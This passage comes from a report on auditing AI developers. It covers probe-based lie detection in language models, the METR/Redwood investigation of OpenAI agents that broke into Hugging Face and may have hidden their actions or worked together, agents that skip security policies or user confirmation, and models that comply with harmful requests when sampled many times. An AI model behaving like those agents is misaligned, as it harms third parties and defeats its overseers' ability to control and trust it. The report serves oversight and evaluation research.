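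Working at the developer's offices gives the auditor more freedom to try one test, look at the result and immediately try another, on computers that the developer controls. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit facilities in person. The main drawbacks are cost and travel. An on-site auditor may also have to reveal its test questions to the developer, so the auditor needs some protection for its secrets too.

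The legal protections include confidentiality agreements, training and penalties for leaks, all of which financial auditors already accept. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors working under such rules need not pose a greater risk than the developer's own staff. The auditors may pose less risk, because competitors regularly recruit AI researchers, who take what they know with them.

But a confidentiality agreement can give the developer control over what the auditor publishes. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. OpenAI had trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on the method, within a scope it described as intentionally narrow. The confidentiality agreement required METR to send its public account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

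In the same year, Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts of a report on the risks of its models, so METR (2025) could tell the public that the redactions were justified on balance and that the published version marked them accurately. This is a good compromise because readers learn from someone outside the company whether the missing passages matter. Legislators could require the same of auditors in Illinois, where the audited company will redact the auditor's report.

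### Can more tests make up for less access?

If a developer refuses to open its model, an auditor might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this works by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They jointly varied access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power, measured by the size of the probe. When two combinations gave equally good results, the auditor could trade one for the other.

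At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

| Task | Systems audited | Amount of data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
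| Detecting altered answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detecting lies | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each probe's estimate was from the true gap. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Adding queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

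The gap is measured from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If the auditor of the hiring tool tests it on 50 men and 50 women, the estimate of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.19, and the true gap could be close to zero. With 5,000 of each, the margin falls to about 0.02. Looking inside the tool would not make the small sample more representative. It also would not have helped New York's auditors much, because they often lacked data on applicants' race or sex.

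In the second task, the auditor must decide whether a developer has reported the model's real answer to the auditor's question or an altered one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

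Probes that received only the final answers scored about 0.50, regardless of probe size or number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

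A plausible yes or no doesn't show which question the model was answering, but the model's early layers still contain information about the question. If a developer offered unlimited queries instead of internal access, this auditor would therefore gain nothing useful. Even with all the layers, the average score is only about 0.69, which might justify looking more closely at a developer but is hardly enough to support an accusation.

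The result also qualifies Cen and Alur's argument that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor receives the system's real answers. Journalists and researchers who test a public product as ordinary customers have less reason to worry about this, because the company may not know it is being audited. An auditor who tests an unreleased model through a special connection can't count on the company being unaware of the audit.

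For the third task, which concerned lies, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true or false. In some, the instructions told the model to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to hidden layers helped most, but nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. That layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. More transcripts helped when the auditor could see no hidden layers, but they did not fully make up for the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts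 and one layer, they reached 0.98.

These averages hide differences between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. For the Mistral model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on the access needed for Gemma could give an auditor of the Mistral model too little.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new test, a model claimed not to know something after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On this second test, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

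When the probes used hidden layers, extra transcripts made them slightly worse on average at detecting new lies. Extra access also made them worse at detecting some kinds of new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lied for another reason. An auditor who reported the 0.99 figure without explaining which lies the test covered would badly mislead a regulator.

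Even a detector that scores 0.99 can be wrong about most of the replies it flags if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about one in six flagged replies will be a lie.

### What small simulated audits can show

The three tasks differ because the evidence is in different places. A fairness gap shows up in the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can detect it from those alone. Signs that an answer doesn't belong to the question remain mainly in the model's internal activations. The study did not cover questions about what managers knew, but presumably neither outputs nor activations would answer them. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each audit objective.

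Their numbers are a weak basis for writing such rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five input features and learned from invented data, so they were far simpler than a commercial hiring tool. The researchers could also train their probes on thousands of examples with known correct answers, whereas a real auditor rarely knows which of a model's replies are lies. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so the results are probably better than an auditor with one attempt could expect. However, a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

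The experiments also did not test most of the methods for which Casper and colleagues want access. They used probes to read activations, but did not involve attacking the models, training them further or examining their training data, so the diminishing returns from extra hidden layers are not evidence that those methods add little. The experiments also defined "computing power" narrowly, whereas an auditor's largest expense may be running the audited model or reading its outputs.

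### Access in practice at OpenAI

All of these resources mattered when METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July the three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking had contributed.

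The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. METR had included all three in its own proposal for such investigations. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

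The investigators had a lot of organisational access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the system the agents used to communicate. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had to ask OpenAI for records and could not collect them directly from its systems.

They also could not send a single query to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the most direct way of answering the question OpenAI had added, which was whether the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. Ideally, an investigator would run the same model again with a different test and compare the results. Transcripts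 show what the agents did and how they reasoned at the time, but can only suggest what they would have done under a different test. Keeping a copy of the model in a secure room might have allowed the comparison while still containing the model.

### How the answer changed with more data

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected and received about 200 more before they left. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were.

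OpenAI invited the auditors back in early August, and they checked how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the communication records and identified 15 that concerned the attack. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages, and at first found only three. OpenAI, which had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

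For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. The transcripts came from a simple search that the investigators could understand and verify. When the investigators repeated their check with another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" during this last visit.

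If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, OpenAI could have published a report by respected outsiders that was based on less than half of the evidence. The investigators avoided this because they had a second set of records to check the first against. Auditors of other companies could also insist on a second set. For example, an auditor who receives a folder of incident reports could draw a random sample of customer complaints and see how many appear in the folder.

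The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in full in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credits for its models and, over the three visits, raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They used most of this on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

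Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, though OpenAI would presumably have objected to sending its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have provided a second opinion without the transcripts leaving the company.

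### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. For example, it limited the public version of the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

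As a partial safeguard, the first page includes a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. If the investigators and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the statement would have had to reflect that. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

To their credit, Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Still, voluntary access can affect even passages that OpenAI did not edit or redact, and a redaction notice would not reveal this.

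### A good precedent or a disabling set of limits?

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for similar independent investigations. OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, shared unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when the evidence proved incomplete. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI granted this access voluntarily.

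The outside report was also far more revealing than OpenAI's own, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complains that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and lacked self-reflection. Narrow access can evidently still produce a lot of new information.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but argue that a company with so much at stake should not decide who investigates it and what they see. They also consider three people and six days plainly inadequate for an incident of this size. Cotra, one of the investigators, partly agrees. She wrote afterwards that the public should not have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in outsiders or share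 data.

Ottenheimer makes a different objection, that policymakers "received a claim and no artifact to replay". Other researchers cannot obtain the transcripts, so they cannot repeat the analysis or check it for mistakes. Legislators still soon began asking about the incident. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

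The investigators set a good precedent in one respect by explaining exactly what they had and had not seen. A regulator can therefore rely on the report for fairly well-supported answers to most of the seven questions, over a period of about a week. The report does not show that OpenAI's safeguards now work. It also does not confirm the company's own account, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

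Some of the limits would have affected any investigator. Even a team with legal powers and a year to work would have needed AI to read that many transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates and the number of days and reserved the right to redact, and it could have agreed to different terms. A later investigation could keep the confidentiality rules but let the investigators decide which records to sample and have someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions.

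## Which harms of large language models can an audit detect?

An auditor with good access can quickly find some harms of language models. A few hundred questions may be enough to show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But asking more questions would not show whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully, or whether a year of daily conversations has made a user lonelier.

### The first lists of harms

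Researchers listed harms of large language models before most people had used one. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. They objected to the energy used in training and to collections of text so large that nobody knew what was in them. They warned that models would pick up the prejudices in that text and that readers would mistake fluent sentences for understanding.

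Later that year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, disclosure of private information, false information, malicious use, harms from chatting with a humanlike system, and environmental and economic harm. The team, mostly from DeepMind, labelled each risk as observed or anticipated, and expected to have missed some that would take time to become visible.

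*The AI risk repository*, a database that combines many such lists, used a later version of this taxonomy as its starting point in 2024. The four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors include many of the same risks. These lists help an auditor decide what to look for, but the evidence that would reveal a harm depends on the model's training data, how many people use it and what they do with it.

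### Scale: rare failures among a billion users

Language models answer so many people that even a very rare failure can happen every day. If an auditor gives a chatbot 10,000 representative questions and finds no harmful replies, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or 3 failures in 10,000, compared with about 0.3% in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations.

OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each of them had one relevant exchange a week, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 failures a week. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to 360 a week, the auditor would need ten million tests without a failure.

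Even the limit of 360,000 holds only if the questions resemble real use and graders recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 720,000. The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent and that the developer doesn't change the chatbot after the test. The number of relevant exchanges varies too, since few people ask about drug interactions every week.

A representative sample of questions is a poor test of how a chatbot handles rare subjects. About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five such messages, far too few to judge how well ChatGPT responds to suicidal users.

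OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. These tests are useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but the company warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. An auditor could estimate the real-world rate by randomly sampling 10,000 messages about suicide, but would need access to private conversations and a reliable way to identify those messages.

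### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so one safe reply does not show that the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to get around the safeguards. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, using the most likely word at each step, it complied with 1.6% of requests. When the researchers tried each request 10,000 times, the model complied at least once with 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

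An automated judge graded the replies, and even a very small error rate could distort such totals. A judge that mislabelled one safe reply in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each. An auditor using this method should check the flagged replies by hand.

Asking every question 10,000 times also takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of tries by making a deliberately unsafe version of each model, which often gives harmful replies, and then correcting for the difference. For example, if 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 2,000 times more likely than the original to produce each one, then each harmful reply counts as 1/2,000 of a reply. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

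The researchers made the unsafe version by altering the model's activations, which an auditor with black-box access could not do. The method also gives the rate for only one question at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate a hundredfold or more.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest questions in a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger one. They estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful reply, then measure how quickly the probability for the worst question rises as they add more questions. For example, the probability might be 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. Under their method, each further tenfold increase in questions shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third,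 so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests, 34% of worst-question forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. The researchers tested it on increases of up to 1,000-fold in the number of questions, but going from 10,000 tests to 1.2 billion exchanges is a 120,000-fold increase.

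### What monitoring real use adds

A developer that monitors real conversations can find failures on subjects that no auditor thought to test, and can detect changes in how people use the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people now use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks, and that its users have become more international. A set of test questions that was representative two years ago is probably no longer representative.

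But a company can easily miss problems it isn't searching for. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a press investigation in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. An auditor should therefore ask what a company's monitoring covers as well as what it has found.

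Some effects of scale also involve more than one company. Weidinger and colleagues worried that false information from language models could erode trust in shared information. An auditor can count one chatbot's false statements but cannot separate their effect on public trust from that of other chatbots, social media and politicians.

### Data: what the model learned from

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. This text can include private details, copyrighted books and hate speech. An auditor can test whether a model has memorised a document by giving it the opening and checking whether it continues word for word. If the model reproduces three pages of an obscure novel, the developer almost certainly trained it on that text.

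If the model does not reproduce the novel, the auditor learns much less. The developer may never have had a copy, or the model may have learned from the novel without memorising it. A filter may also have blocked the reply.

Leaks of personal information are harder to find, because the auditor often does not know whose details to look for. A model might recite a stranger's phone number only in response to an odd prompt the auditor never tries. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that a model can infer private facts correctly. It might guess from a woman's posts that she is pregnant, even if its training data did not mention the pregnancy. The guess could cause her the same harm as a leak, but removing private records from the training data would not prevent it.

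Access to the training data would make these tests much stronger. An auditor could search the data for phone numbers, choose 1,000 at random, give the model the text before each one and count how many it completed. If it completed none, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the share of such numbers it would complete at about 0.3%.

### Why outputs cannot show whether collection was lawful

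Suppose one developer buys a novel and scans it, while another downloads the same text from a pirate site. If they otherwise train their models identically, the models will behave identically, so no test of their outputs could show which developer used the pirated copy.

To check how a developer obtained its training data, an auditor needs records of where each file came from, when the developer copied it and under what licence. For personal information, the auditor would also want to know whether people had consented to its use or asked the developer to delete it. An auditor could choose 200 documents from the training data and trace each one back to its source. This would establish facts a court could use, but the court would still have to decide whether the copying was lawful.

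The developer may not have these records. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the situation where nobody documented a data set during collection and it is now too large to document. They advised developers to collect only as much data as they could document thoroughly. That would rule out many of the largest data sets, but a weaker version seems practical, in which developers record the source of each batch and the filters they applied as the data comes in.

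Records of data filters matter because removing text can also affect how a model behaves. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, left out any page containing one of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. Bender and colleagues argue that this filter would also have removed pages written by and for LGBTQ people. An auditor who tested only outputs might notice that a model handled questions from gay users badly, but would not know this filter was a possible cause.

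An auditor with access to the data can also count harmful material directly. Researchers who examined the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. OpenAI did not release the training data for the next model, GPT-3, so outsiders could not make the same count.

Outputs are better evidence of bias. If a model shortlists job applicants, an auditor can calculate an impact ratio, as New York's auditors do. Bias is harder to measure when the model writes stories or gives advice, because there is no selection to count. Auditors often use other software to score such text for toxicity, but Bender and colleagues warn that these scores can be biased too. Perspective API, a widely used scoring tool, tended to rate sentences as more toxic if they mentioned a marginalised group.

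An auditor must also choose which groups to compare. An audit based on American categories of race and gender could miss caste discrimination in India. People also disagree about what counts as offensive. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that men and women judge online sexual harassment differently. An auditor can therefore report that a model treated two groups differently on a particular measure, but not that it is free of bias.

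### Misuse: what a model can do and whom it would help

A model capable of answering difficult questions about viruses does not necessarily make a terrorist more dangerous, because the developer's safeguards may block the relevant answers, or a beginner may be unable to use those answers in a laboratory. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence of what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much it would help a real person.

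Auditors can test a model's capability by switching off its safeguards and asking it questions written by experts. They can then switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them. The result depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If safeguards block 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18%.

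OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence. To judge how well such a policy works, an auditor would need records of how quickly the company closed accounts and how often the same people opened new ones. Bans offer no protection once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can run a copy without the developer seeing how they use it.

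Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have access to it with those who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little experience of working in one. In the summer of 2025, they randomly gave half of the participants only the internet and the other half the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they received no scientific instructions.

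The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter

With so few successes, any benefit from AI was difficult to detect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

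There were also some signs that AI had helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked the share of each group that reached each of 22 steps, and it was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. In an analysis planned after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

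The models have changed since the trial. Most of its sessions took place before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and participants had Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The models in the trial often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a newer model that got these right might help much more. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people have had more practice with AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

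The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who completed the core tasks did not show that they could carry out a whole project. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial did not test whether they work. People using the public products might have received less help.

The results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. If a regulator required a trial like this for every new model, the developer might replace the model before the results came out. A quicker check would be to give each new model the tasks that earlier models failed. If it chose the right DNA fragments every time, for example, the 2025 trial would be much less reassuring.

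An audit of one developer cannot show how much that developer adds to the overall danger. Someone refused by one chatbot may get the answer from another, or collect parts of it from several. The danger also depends on how many people want to cause such harm, which intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate than auditors.

### Harms that build up over months

A harmful relationship with a chatbot may consist of hundreds of messages that look harmless on their own. Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, became convinced during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read a lengthy record of the conversations and was horrified. An auditor who tested single replies could easily have missed the pattern that Adler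 saw.

Sometimes a chatbot's records are almost the only evidence. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Interviews with them after her death could not have replaced the chatbot's records.

Auditors can and should simulate long conversations, because safeguards that work at first may fail later. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its software sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI later estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

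In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The score for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. However, OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, with advice from clinicians, and the clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator that set a pass mark of 95% would have to decide whose judgement to use in scoring the replies.

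OpenAI also estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. An auditor could ask for the actual rates and check how the company had counted unsatisfactory replies.

Outsiders can find some failures without any special access. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media reached this conclusion in October 2026, after the chatbot failed in five key areas during extensive testing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the chatbot's alerts to parents had not worked. An auditor could check such alerts by linking a test teen account to a test parent account, typing worrying messages and seeing whether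 a warning arrives. Finding out whether the warnings help families would take much longer.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. But the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. *Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next, criticised OpenAI for leaving out historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved, and proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

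Studies of emotional dependence face the same difficulty. Heavy users may become lonelier because of the chatbot, or lonely people may use it more. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI published troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025, but some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to the same press investigation. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

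A company could get better evidence by showing break reminders to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users and comparing the two groups' wellbeing three months later. An auditor probably could not run this experiment alone, but could ask whether the company had tried anything similar and what its managers did with the results.

Courts examine individual cases, such as a family's lawsuit over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death, which KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* mentions. In such a case, a court can order the company to hand over conversations and internal warnings, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. That evidence may show what the chatbot told one person and whether the company knew of the danger, but not how often the same thing happens to others. An audit can measure how often a chatbot fails in tests, but a score of 91%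 on test conversations would not show how ChatGPT had replied to that boy.

### The evidence a regulator would need

An audit of one company can supply most of the evidence in the second and third columns of this table, but the studies of users may take longer than a yearly audit allows.

| Harm | Tests of the model or product | Records and field data | What an audit of one company cannot settle |
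|---|---|---|---|
| Rare dangerous replies | Representative questions, difficult cases and repeated tries at the same question | Failures in real conversations, and a description of what the company's monitoring searches for | The combined effect of many chatbots |
| Leaks of personal information | Prompts taken from the training data | The training data, its sources and requests for deletion | Harm from details that are also available elsewhere |
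| Use of copyrighted work | Checks for word-for-word copying | The source, date and licence of each file | Whether the copying was lawful, and its effect on writers' incomes |
| Bias and toxic language | Matched prompts about different groups | Data sources, filters and results for real users | Which differences a society considers unfair |
| Help with weapons | Expert questions with safeguards off, and attempts to get past them when they are on | Trials with people, and records of banned accounts | How many people intend harm, and what help they can get from other models |
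| Emotional dependence | Long simulated conversations | Studies that follow users for months, preferably with random assignment | Effects of using several chatbots, and wider changes in how people relate to one another |
| Self-harm | Difficult conversations, both short and long, and tests of alerts to parents | Conversation records that clinicians have reviewed, and reports of deaths and injuries | Whether the company is legally responsible for a particular death |

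## How long and how widely does a test result hold?

GPT-5 scored 91% on OpenAI's test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that score is now a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves because OpenAI has released several newer models since October 2025. Even when the score was new, it could have misled a regulator if the test measured the wrong thing or if real users wrote differently from the imaginary users in the test.

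### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it claims to measure. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a hiring tool that predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. An employer sees a low score, decides the applicant lacks diligence and rejects them. The prediction may be accurate, but people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the tool has not measured diligence.

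Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a test of "harmlessness" counts how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score, even though it would turn away a nurse asking how to treat an overdose.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced tests of language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. The review covers articles up to 2024, and newer tests may be better.

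An AI agent can also get the right result in the wrong way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that agents may bypass security policies or ignore a requirement to ask the user for confirmation. A test that checks only whether the task was finished would give such an agent a full score, so an auditor should also read the log of its actions.

### Does the result carry over to real use?

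A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test, for the people and settings that matter. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and others (2026), in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone. But people using the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual sources of information, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. Some users left out important details, the models misinterpreted some of what users told them, and users did not always follow good advice. An auditor who tested only the models' medical knowledge would have missed these problems.

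The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, where models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety tests for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found that they knew about the problem but were unsure how to solve it.

A model's score on a safety test also depends on how testers run the test and is not a fixed property of the model, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared five such tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search also changes a model's output. An auditor who tests a model through the interface for software developers may therefore get different answers than a member of the public gets in the app.

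### Right once or right every time?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 sets of four, each with an original question and three close variants, which might change the names or rearrange the objects. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question six times.

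The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a set correctly four times in a row, so one mistake in 16 answers counted as a failure. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

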